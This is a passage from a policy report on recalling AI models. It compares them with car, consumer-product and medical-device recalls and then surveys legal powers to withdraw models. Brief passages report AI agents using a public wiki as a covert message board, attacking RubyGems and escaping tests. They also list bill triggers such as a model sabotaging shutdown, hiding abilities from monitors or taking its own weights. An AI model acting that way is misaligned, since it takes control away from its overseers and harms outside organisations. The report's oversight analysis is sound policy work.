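The protection a company gets from using several suppliers also depends on whether their models fail independently. Suppose each of three models is unavailable on 1% of days. If the causes are unrelated, all three are unavailable on one day in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). But if a shared problem causes a tenth of each model's unavailable days, all three are unavailable on at least one day in a thousand.

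The models might share a fault because their developers use similar methods and training data. The Fable 5 suspension was nearly an example, since Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 and rival models could write the same demonstration of an attack. If the US government had judged this behaviour too dangerous in any model, it would have had to withdraw all of them to be consistent, and customers could not have gone back to Opus 4.8.

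Nobody has tried to withdraw all the leading models at once, so there is no direct evidence of what would happen. Italy came closest, but it blocked only one product, and few people had been using it for long. Evidence that people cope with losing GPT-4o or Claude doesn't show that society could cope in Christiano's scenario, where it depends on AI systems as a whole.

### Competitors and the decision to withdraw

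Substitutes make it easier for users to give up a model, but they also make a developer less willing to withdraw it. Suppose a company's model earns $50 million a month and contributes to 100 cases of serious fraud. If the company withdraws it, most customers move to rival models with the same weakness, and so do the people behind 80 of the frauds. The company gives up all its revenue from the model to prevent 20 cases. If all the companies withdrew their models together, they would prevent all 100 cases without losing customers to one another.

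Anthropic felt this kind of pressure soon after Fable 5 returned. Because it was short of computing power, it had planned to remove the model from its subscriptions after 7 July and charge for use separately. Instead, it announced that its more expensive subscriptions would include the model from 20 July. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, thinks competition, mainly from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, made the original plan untenable, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without the company's best model. The plan was unrelated to safety, but a company that wanted to restrict its best model for safety reasons would face the same customers and competitors.

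The loyalty that Kim found among programmers does not remove this problem. Most stayed because the company that retired their model offered a newer one. A developer that discovers a serious fault in its newest and best model has only older and weaker models to offer, while its competitors may have something better. It therefore risks little by retiring old models, but much more by withdrawing the one that customers most want.

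## What product recalls achieve in other industries

Carmakers and toymakers also lose money when they take a product back, but they do it routinely. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration processed 1,073 recalls in 2024, covering more than 35 million vehicles and pieces of equipment, according to its report *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026). Recalls vary widely in the share of products they fix. A little over a year after a typical car recall, owners have had about 60% of the cars repaired. The figure is about 6% for household goods already in people's homes, and it was 98% for one large software recall by Tesla.

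### How a car recall works

A US car recall has five steps:

1. The manufacturer or NHTSA decides that a vehicle has a safety defect or breaks a federal safety standard.
2. The manufacturer files a report with NHTSA that identifies the vehicles, describes the problem and sets out a free remedy.
3. Within 60 days, it writes to the registered owners by first-class mail. If the remedy isn't ready, it has to write again later.
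4. The owner takes the car to a dealer, who repairs it.
5. The manufacturer tells NHTSA how many cars dealers have repaired, every quarter for two years and then once a year for three more.

The manufacturer can look for owners in state registration records, because every car has its own identification number. NHTSA measures success by the completion rate, which is the share of recalled cars that have been repaired, excluding those scrapped, exported or stolen. If a company recalls 100,000 cars, owners have scrapped 10,000 of them and dealers repair 60,000, the rate is 60,000 out of 90,000, or 67%. Cars that a dealer inspects and finds need no repair count as repaired.

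For recalls by major manufacturers between 2010 and 2022, the completion rate after five quarters was 61%, according to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025). The rate was lowest in 2015, at 52%, and highest in 2022, at 69%.

The repair rate is much lower for older cars. In recalls from 2018 to 2022, it was 84.1% if the oldest car involved was no more than three years old, 62.6% if it was four to nine, and 34.2% if it was ten or older. (NHTSA's summary table swaps the last two figures, as its breakdown by model year shows.) People with new cars still go to the dealer for servicing, and the dealer has their phone number and hopes to sell them another car. Older cars pass from owner to owner and go to independent garages. In older recalls, up to 30% of the unrepaired cars change owner or address every year, so the recall letter often goes to someone who sold the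 car long ago.

The speed of the remedy matters too. NHTSA found completion rates of roughly 80% when the manufacturer offered a remedy within 60 days of reporting the defect, and roughly 50% when owners had to wait more than a year. Some of this gap may have other causes, since the slowest recalls include ones with very old cars and scarce parts. But owners who call the dealer and learn that the part isn't available may well not call again.

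Many car owners who get a recall letter ignore it. An independent monitor studied why during the Takata airbag recall, and NHTSA summarises the findings. Some people took the letter for a scam or an advertisement. Others thought the airbag might fail to inflate, when the danger was that it would explode and fire shrapnel into the car. In a 2018 survey, 40% of owners gave inconvenience as their main reason for not getting the repair. Dealers do the repair for free, but an owner may lose a day's wages or be without the family's only car.

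Vehicle recall notices worked better when they came from somebody the owner trusted. Letters from state motor vehicle departments produced two to three times as many repairs as the manufacturers' letters alone, and emails from a toll road operator in Virginia did eight to ten times better than other methods. These results come from trials in one unusually well-funded recall, and NHTSA admits that there is little scholarly research on what makes owners respond.

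Requiring owners to get recall repairs works better than sending them letters. In the United States, NHTSA cannot force an owner to get a repair, and selling a used car with an open recall is legal in most cases. Australia refused to register cars with unrepaired Takata airbags and reached a 99.9% completion rate. NHTSA warns that a similar American rule would fall hardest on poorer households, which own more of the older cars and have fewer other ways to get around.

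### The Takata airbags

Takata, a Japanese supplier, made airbag inflators that can burst and spray metal at the people in the car. Years of heat and humidity make the explosive inside less stable, so the danger grows as the car ages. American carmakers and importers have recalled more than 67 million of these airbags, which have killed 28 people in the United States and injured at least 400, according to NHTSA's *Consumer Alert* of February 2026. Worldwide, recalls cover about 100 million of the airbags (Michigan Public, 2024).

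The Takata airbag recall, the largest car recall in US history, is still unfinished. In May 2024, ten years after the national recall began, CARFAX, a company that tracks the history of individual vehicles, found 6.4 million cars in the US with unrepaired airbags (CollisionWeek, *CARFAX Reports 6.4 Million Vehicles Need Takata Airbags Replaced*, 2024). The number fell to 5.7 million by April 2025 (Carrier Management, 2025) and to 4.8 million in 2026, according to the trade newsletter Dealership Guy. That is about 12% of the more than 40 million recalled vehicles.

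Repairs account for only part of this decline. CARFAX estimates that owners scrap 4.5% of vehicles each year. At that rate, owners would have scrapped about 560,000 of the 6.4 million cars within two years without repairing them, which is about a third of the decline. The true share is probably higher, because these cars are much older than average.

The Takata airbag recall went slowly at first because there weren't enough replacement inflators. NHTSA took control of the supply and sent parts first to the most dangerous cars, which were older ones in hot and humid places. Stronger warnings also helped. When Ford told owners of certain 2006 Ranger trucks to stop driving them, the repair rate rose from 6% in January 2018 to 82% in October, according to NHTSA. Fiat Chrysler did not issue a stop-driving warning for all its remaining Takata vehicles until February 2026, when about 225,000 were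 still unrepaired.

Takata's airbag inflators were in cars from 19 manufacturers, so the case resembles a fault in a model that many companies have built into their products. Takata went bankrupt, but the repairs continued because US law makes each carmaker responsible for the whole car, including parts from suppliers. Someone who downloads a fourth-generation descendant of an open-weight model usually can't turn to a company with that responsibility.

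### Recalls by software update

A manufacturer can fix faulty software in a connected car by sending the car an update. Tesla did this after NHTSA investigated Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed but requires the driver to keep paying attention. NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. It began raising its concerns with Tesla in October 2023, and Tesla filed a recall of about 2 million cars on 12 December, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and promised an update with better controls.

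NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 89.7% of 2,031,220 cars had the update by the end of March 2024. After five quarters the figure was 98.4%, compared with 61% for car recalls in general. By the end of 2025, only 23,728 cars still lacked it.

But the update may not have worked well. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, listing 20 crashes of cars that already had it. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. In NHTSA's own tests with the driver-monitoring camera covered, warnings began no differently in updated and older cars, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). The agency also asked Tesla how it had used research on human behaviour to design the fix, according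 to the Associated Press (2024). Opening an inquiry does not establish that a remedy failed, and 20 crashes among 2 million cars are little evidence without a comparison, but the camera test is direct evidence that the update left at least one weakness unfixed.

The completion rate is the share of recalled cars that have received the remedy. Multiplying it by the remedy's effectiveness gives an estimate of how much harm the recall prevents. A new inflator removes nearly all the danger from a car with a Takata airbag, so fixing 61% of equally dangerous cars prevents about 61% of the injuries. If a software update reaches 98% of cars but prevents only a fifth of the crashes those cars would have had, it prevents about 20% of crashes overall. AI developers are in a similar position to Tesla. They can update a hosted model almost instantly, but the faults they try to fix often involve the way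 people use the model, which a new filter or more training may only partly change.

Robotaxis are even closer to hosted AI, because one company owns the whole fleet and no private owner has to do anything. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed a recall of 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 because their software sometimes drove them into gates and chains. It had finished installing the remedy the previous December, so the completion rate was 100% before the public heard of the recall. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles that might drive past school buses stopped for children. It could reach every vehicle within days and had again updated them before the recall, but the first remedy didn't solve the problem. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported that the cars continued to pass its buses after the update.

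### Household goods

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees recalls of toys, furniture, appliances and thousands of other products. At a workshop in 2017, it put the overall correction rate at 65%, about as high as the figure for cars, but that total includes goods in warehouses and shops, where a company can find them easily. For products that consumers had already taken home, the rate was about 6%.

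Many recalled products are never corrected, mainly because companies often don't know who has them. A shop that sells a toaster for cash keeps no record of the buyer, and few people send in the registration card, so the company has to rely on press releases and notices that most buyers never see. According to the CPSC, recalls work much better when the company can contact buyers directly, and about half of the products are then corrected. Price also matters, since few people will post a $10 toy back for a refund.

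The 6% figure somewhat exaggerates the remaining danger. People throw household goods away without telling anyone, and a recalled toaster in a landfill still counts as uncorrected, whereas NHTSA subtracts the scrapped cars it knows about. But some dangerous products stay in use. In April 2019 Fisher-Price recalled 4.7 million Rock 'n Play sleepers after babies had died in them. The CPSC announced the recall again in January 2023 because at least eight more babies had died in the sleepers since the first announcement. Parents give such products to friends or sell them second-hand, and the new owner may never have heard of the recall.

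Samsung's recall of the Galaxy Note 7, a phone whose battery could catch fire, shows how much a recall can achieve under favourable conditions. The phone was expensive, Samsung offered a full refund or exchange, phone networks knew who their customers were, and airlines would not let anyone board with one. By early December 2016, two months after Samsung stopped selling the phone, it had recovered 93% of those in the United States. It then announced an update that would stop the rest from charging.

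Verizon, one of the biggest American networks, at first refused to distribute this update, but relented in January. It argued that customers with no other phone would be unable to call for help, and that it did not want to cut them off during the holidays. So a company delayed remotely disabling a phone that could catch fire, even though replacements were free, because some customers depended on it.

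### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the term "recall" for both removals and corrections of medical devices. If a recalled device is on a hospital shelf, the hospital can simply check the serial number and send it back. If the device is inside a patient, removing it may be more dangerous than the fault.

In October 2007, Medtronic stopped selling its Sprint Fidelis leads, thin wires that connect an implanted defibrillator to the heart, because some had fractured. A broken lead can give the patient painful shocks or fail to deliver a life-saving one. The company asked hospitals to return unused leads. But surgeons had already implanted about 268,000 worldwide, and Medtronic advised against routinely taking them out. Its data suggested that about 2.3% would fracture within 30 months, and removing a lead can cause serious injury or death. Most patients kept their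 leads, and doctors monitored them more closely.

Some implants now accept software updates, though these have risks too. In 2017 Abbott issued an update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States to fix a security flaw that could have let a nearby attacker change their settings. Patients had to visit a clinic to get it. Based on earlier updates, Abbott estimated a 0.003% chance that the update would completely disable a pacemaker, or about 14 cases if every patient got it. Nobody had yet reported an attack, so the FDA told patients and doctors to discuss whether the update was worthwhile.

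Many institutions will be in a similar position with AI. A hospital that has built a model into its emergency department has to weigh the harm from the fault against that from removing the model suddenly, and may sensibly decide to keep using it under closer supervision until a replacement is ready. Defibrillator recalls may be easier to manage, though, because the patient has a surgeon, the device has a serial number, and the manufacturer knows the device exists.

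The FDA also regulates medical devices that contain AI, mostly programs that analyse scans and other measurements. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 such devices that the agency had authorised by November 2024. It found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (about 6%). The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

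These early recalls suggest that ordinary use soon exposes faults that the checks before release missed. Most of the devices reached the market by a route that requires the maker to show similarity to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial. The study doesn't show how many hospitals applied each correction or how many faults nobody noticed. These devices also differ greatly from chatbots. Each does a narrow task, so a hospital can compare its answers with a later diagnosis, and its maker has a legal duty to report serious problems. Most uses of a general-purpose model have neither this kind of check nor a legal duty to report.

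### How well the comparison fits AI

A recall's success depends largely on whether anyone can trace the units, whether someone is responsible for fixing them, whether the remedy is free and easy, whether users have a substitute, and whether they can copy the product or refuse the remedy.

| Product | Traceable? | Who is responsible? | Free remedy? | Substitute? | Can the holder copy it or refuse the remedy? |
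|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car with a faulty part | Yes, but owners' addresses go out of date | Carmaker | Yes, at a dealer | Sometimes a loan car | Cannot copy; can usually refuse |
| Car with faulty software | Yes | Carmaker | Yes, sent to the car | Rarely needed | Cannot easily copy; can sometimes refuse or reverse it |
| Household product | Rarely after sale | Maker, importer or seller | Usually, but often not worth the effort | Usually | Cannot copy; can ignore the recall |
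| Implanted medical device | Usually, through hospital records | Manufacturer | Varies, and surgery has its own risks | Often only another implant | Cannot copy; patient can refuse |
| Hosted AI model | Yes, by account | Developer or cloud host | Usually, but it may block useful work | Usually another model | Cannot copy the weights; cannot refuse a change on the server |
| Open-weight AI model | No | Unclear once others have changed it | A new version, if someone makes one | Usually another model | Can copy without limit and refuse |

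Hosted AI does better than cars on most of these points. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all its users in an evening, whereas after twelve years the carmakers still had 4.8 million vehicles left. AI companies can therefore recall hosted models at least as well as carmakers recall cars, contrary to what critics say. The comparison suggests that a regulator should expect much more of a company that runs its own model than of Ford.

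One advantage of car recalls is that carmakers and regulators have agreed in advance what a recall is for. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to report it, offer a free remedy and publish quarterly reports on its progress. Developers of hosted models publish no comparable report on how many customers are still using a faulty pinned version, although they could produce one from their own records in minutes.

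How well the comparison applies to open weights depends on why people keep the old version. A small business owner who learns that their open model gives wrong doses wants the fault fixed, just as most drivers want a safe airbag. In such cases, recalls of cars and household goods are quite a useful guide. Developers should expect a poor response to an announcement on a website, and a better one if they can write directly to the people who downloaded the model. Meta asked people for their name and email address before they could download Llama from its official page, which gave it something like a product register. Hugging Face, like a state motor vehicle department, could act as a familiar third party that warns people about the files they use. The replacement should also work without changes to the user's software, since inconvenience was the biggest obstacle even when the fault was an exploding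 airbag.

As a stronger measure, cloud companies could refuse to run a faulty version of a model, much as Australian states refused to register unrepaired cars for road use. People could still run the faulty version on private machines.

Someone who keeps an old model because it will help with a crime doesn't want a remedy. For such people, published weights are more like leaked information than a defective product. In May 2013 the Texan group Defense Distributed published the design files for a plastic pistol that anyone could make with a 3D printer. Within days the US State Department ordered the group to take them down, but people had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times, and copies spread to file-sharing sites. Like weights on a hard disk, the files were harmless in themselves, but each copy let its holder make as many guns as they wanted.

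After a leak, changing whatever the information unlocks usually makes more sense than trying to get the information back. A company that loses its customers' passwords makes everyone choose a new one. For a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software, the equivalent is to repair the software first, as Thinking Machines Lab proposes. This works only for things people can change, and they can't replace their lungs after a model has explained how to make a virus more infectious.

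The comparison with leaked information can also make open weights seem more dangerous than they are. Anyone can use a leaked password, but running a large model takes expensive hardware and some skill. Models also go out of date. At CARFAX's scrapping rate, half of a group of faulty cars would still be on the road after 15 years. Most users of a language model move to a better one much sooner, so ordinary use of a faulty version may decline faster than any recall could reduce the use of faulty old cars. But a weights file doesn't wear out, and someone who wants one particular dangerous ability may have no reason to upgrade.

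### When partial recovery is enough

For most products, the total harm is roughly the number of units in use multiplied by the risk from each. Every repair therefore prevents some harm, and a recall that reaches 60% of units is well worth doing. It prevents even more harm if the riskiest units are repaired first. Suppose 20 out of 100 cars are in hot, humid places and each carries ten times the risk of the others. Repairing those 20 removes 71% of the total risk (200/280). NHTSA used this reasoning to decide who got the first replacement parts in the Takata airbag recall.

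Many faults in AI models are of this kind, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. The developer can also start with the uses that matter most, such as hospitals, even if it can't reach everyone. Recalls can save lives without being complete, so it would be unreasonable to dismiss a correction to an open-weight model because some people will ignore it.

A recall needs to recover a larger share of copies if a single misuse could kill thousands of people. Suppose a million people have a copy of a model, and ten of them would use it for such an attack. A recall that recovered 90% of copies would leave one of the ten with a copy on average, and the chance that at least one still had a copy would be about 65%. Recovering 99.9% would reduce that chance to about 1%. Both figures assume that dangerous people are as likely to return their copies as everybody else.

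An airbag left unrepaired after a recall endangers the people in one car. Recalling an AI model is different, because people who wanted to use it in an attack would keep their copies. If there were ten such people, recovering every other copy would leave the chance of an attack much as it was, and any of the ten could upload the file again.

The collection of smallpox virus samples is probably the nearest thing to a successful recall of something that copies itself. After the disease disappeared in the late 1970s, the World Health Organization persuaded laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over to two official stores, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. Only dozens of laboratories held the virus, the organization knew most of them, and hardly anyone had a reason to keep it. Yet in 2014 a scientist found six forgotten vials in a storage room near Washington,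 some of which still contained live virus. Far more people hold copies of a popular open-weight model, and nobody has a list of who they are.

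## Who has the legal power to order a recall

The European Commission has an explicit power to recall a general-purpose AI model, but it had not publicly used it by mid-October 2026. The US Congress has passed no comparable law, but in June 2026 the US government used export-control law to get two models taken offline worldwide in one evening. Both powers apply to companies, so they work best on hosted models. A government can order a developer to stop supplying published weights, but it needs other powers to deal with people who already have copies.

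### The European Union's recall power

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's supply, withdraw the model or recall it. It may also ask the provider to meet its duties under the Act or reduce a risk. According to the wording published by the Commission, it can demand that a provider reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm such as a chemical attack or a loss of human control. Oddly, the condition for a recall is less strict, since a recall only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would probably still evaluate the model first, because the provider could challenge a recall in the EU's courts.

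A case would normally build up in four steps:

1. The Commission asks the company for documents and information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, it has to state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.
2. If the documents are not enough, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, its AI Office can test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it demand access through an API or to the source code, and appoint independent experts.
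3. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.
4. The Commission requests the restriction, withdrawal or recall. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This gives a company several chances to correct the fault itself, but it is slow for an emergency. The draft procedural rules let the Commission order interim measures. CCIA Europe, a technology trade group, objected in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) that the rules had to stay within the limits of the AI Act.

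The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Before then, the AI Office could only talk to companies informally (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). But companies generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Llama 3.1, released in 2024, is one of these models.

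The AI Office sent its first formal information requests to more than 30 companies at the end of August (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The questions covered safety, security, copyright and transparency. The Commission did not name the recipients. It skipped some developers because it was already in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), so OpenAI and Anthropic may not have received a request.

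The Commission first raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents on 11 September. OpenAI had just confirmed that its AI agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and researchers had published details of an attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a software distribution service. In response, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", and that it was high time the companies got their models under control. OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki but not about RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it is not entirely clear how serious an incident has to be before they must report it.

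In mid-October, the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, but no recall had followed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. This matters for recalls because a company may be testing a model it has not yet released, which leaves nothing on the market to withdraw. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also faced criticism within the EU for enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources.

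The Commission could do much less about published weights. It could order a developer to delete its official download and stop offering the model through an API. People who modify the model usually fall outside Article 93 because, under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, they generally become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Compression and ordinary fine-tuning use far less. If IBM had to recall Granite 3.1, for example, the order would probably bind none of the people who made its 146 derived models. To act against a site that hosts re-uploads, the EU would need another law, such as the Digital Services Act's rules on illegal content, and it is unclear whether those rules would cover a recalled model.

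### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

Export-control law lets the US Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. It also covers "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States gives controlled technology to a foreign national there. The department usually makes rules publicly and in advance, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once. The department had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China before it sent one to Anthropic.

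The letter to Anthropic relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries will obtain it. The firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the Commerce Department a factual basis for worrying about those services, but it knows of no precedent for using that worry to restrict all foreigners worldwide.

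Most of the legal dispute is about what Anthropic was allegedly exporting. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model. The weights fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so controlling them would restrict only Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including the people needed to fix the fault. An answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary for, say, building a cyberweapon. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not block those answers reliably.

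The government therefore had to treat access itself as an export, which its own past decisions make difficult. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using software on a remote server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

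Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also compares access to a model with access to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. Giving a foreigner in the United States object code is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The government could argue that access to a model amounts to a release of its technology because a foreign company can train its own model on the answers. But that is also a laborious reconstruction, so by analogy it should not make access an export.

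The best argument for the government, which Loveless makes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, is that export controls have long covered intangible technology with both civilian and military uses, and that a powerful AI model is such a technology. This is a good argument for controlling the weights, but it does not explain why answering a question would export the model. Under the existing rules, the critics seem to be right about access.

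This did not help Anthropic's customers in time. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). By then the models had been offline for 11 days, and the government lifted the controls a week later. A legally doubtful order can therefore take models offline before a judge rules on it, if the company obeys.

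The US government has since moved towards reviewing models before release. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described a new framework as a de facto licensing system, but the administration had not published the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered.

### Export controls and published weights

Export controls have a large exception for published material. Harvard Law Review notes that the rules do not apply to widely disseminated software, so weights that anyone can download are probably exempt. In January 2025, the Biden administration wrote the first controls on model weights, which covered only unpublished weights. The Trump administration stopped enforcing those controls in May 2025. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* in Tech Policy Press, open-weight models had not been restricted because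 nobody can control their distribution once they are public.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Past failed withdrawals suggest that controls work best before the first upload, while the weights are still on the developer's servers and the exception for published material does not yet apply. After that, the government could try to restrict American companies that run a dangerous model for foreign customers or rent them the hardware to run it, but this would raise the same dispute about remote access as the order to Anthropic.

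The government could also narrow the exception, as it has already done for 3D-printed guns like those of Defense Distributed. Since 2020 the export rules have covered files that a 3D printer can use directly to make a firearm, even if someone has posted them on the internet. A similar rule for model weights above some level of danger would let the Commerce Department require an American developer to get a licence before publishing them, but it would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing on a Chinese site.

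Such a rule would also face a constitutional challenge, because the First Amendment protects much of what people publish. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech and thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections in case they do. American courts are particularly suspicious of orders that forbid publication in advance, but an order about weights can be fully effective only before they are published.

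### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would replace this improvised use of export law with a specific power to shut a model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would hold that power, acting through the head of the US cybersecurity agency. The text of 13 July 2026 still has blanks for the bill's number and committee, and the bill would have no force unless Congress passed it.

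The Secretary would have to write rules requiring large AI companies to be able to do four things:

- Stop the model from processing requests.
- End users' access to it.
- Suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use.
- Shut the model down completely.

The bill takes the term "deployment corrections" and much of its approach from O'Brien and colleagues. The Secretary would have to consider a graduated system in which the response depends on how serious and immediate the danger is. A company might slow the model, disable one of its abilities, or move an operation that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

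The Secretary could issue an emergency order after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. This means that, outside structured testing, the model did at least one of the following:

- It acted in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
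- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights without permission.

The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, save the weights and records, and tell users as far as it could. The government would check that the company had complied. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to reply. No reply would count as a refusal. The shutdown would continue in the meantime. The company could also take the case to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

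A company that disobeyed an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. The bill applies only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from large models, or about $1.4 million a day. For a company just above that threshold, the maximum penalty would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue from those models, so it would have no financial reason to defy an order.

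A company is covered if it meets three conditions. It must operate an AI system trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, or a product that incorporates one. It must offer the system to others through an API, a hosted service or a similar mechanism. It must also have earned, together with its affiliates, at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year.

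These conditions leave out most of the cases in which recall is difficult. A company that publishes weights without hosting the model is probably not covered, since a download is not much like a hosted service. Even if a court decided that a download was covered, the company might earn nothing from it. If 20 companies each earned $40 million a year from running the same published model, and nothing from other large models, the bill would cover none of them, even though they would earn $800 million together. The bill also leaves out cheaply trained models. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at under $6 million.

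The bill would also not cover new companies at first. A start-up that released its first model in March 2027 would have earned nothing from it in 2026, so the bill could not apply to the company before 2028, however dangerous the model was. The bill does not cover a model that a developer uses only internally, unless the developer offers another large model to customers and the government reads the definitions broadly.

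The Secretary would update the definitions every year, taking into account how companies make weights available, and could perhaps extend them to developers of open-weight models. But if the rules then required an off switch for downloaded copies, these developers could comply only by not publishing the weights.

The bill's emergency power could also be used only after a disaster or clear misbehaviour by the model, so a jailbreak that might lead to a disaster would not be enough. On the public evidence, the power would not have authorised the order against Fable 5, since nobody had reported deaths, major damage or a loss of control. The exclusion for structured testing raises the same question as the EU's investigation, because an agent can do real damage outside a test that its developer thought was contained.

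### Deletion orders and California's proposals

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, has already made companies delete models because they mishandled personal data, not because the models were dangerous. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo app company that had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The company had to delete the photos and any models it had developed with them. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar order in 2022 over data it had collected from children without proper parental consent.

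The FTC's power to order an AI model deleted depends on how the company obtained or used data, not on whether the model is safe, so it would not cover a dangerous model trained on lawfully collected data. In 2023 the FTC also required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to tell third parties to delete photos from its facial recognition system and any models built with them. This goes further than an order covering only the company's own files, but it works only if the company knows who received copies. None of these cases involved a large general-purpose model with published weights.

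In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of any of the largest models before they began training it. Developers of open-weight models feared that this would make them responsible for copies they could not control. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, amended the requirement to cover only models and derivatives in the developer's control, which made it possible to meet but excluded downloaded copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

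In September 2026 Newsom returned to the subject by setting up a working group to consider, among other things, whether to require developers to be able to switch their models off. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* that Anthropic sent the governor its proposals on 15 October. Under these proposals, independent evaluators would tell the state's attorney general about dangerous models. If a catastrophe seemed possible in the near term, the attorney general could seek a court order halting a model's release, internal use or further development.

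Anthropic agreed that every leading AI company should be able to shut its models down quickly, but warned that a law that covered only shutdowns could create a false sense of security. It wanted to add narrower measures, such as turning off one AI agent or one customer's access. OpenAI also supported shutdown controls, but not court orders to block risky models. Of these proposals, Anthropic's is the most useful for open weights, because a court could act before the weights are published, without waiting for deaths. It would still have no effect on developers beyond the reach of American courts.

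| Power | Who decides | Trigger | Possible effect on published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | A recall is necessary and appropriate | The developer stops supplying them in the EU |
| US export controls | Commerce Department | A security risk from foreign access | Might block publication; little effect afterwards |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | Deaths, major damage, or a model that evades control | Almost none |
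| FTC deletion order | FTC, usually through a settlement | Unlawful collection or use of data | The company deletes its own copies |
| Anthropic's proposal for California | A court, at the attorney general's request | A near-term risk of catastrophic harm | Could block publication |

### Error, political misuse and disruption

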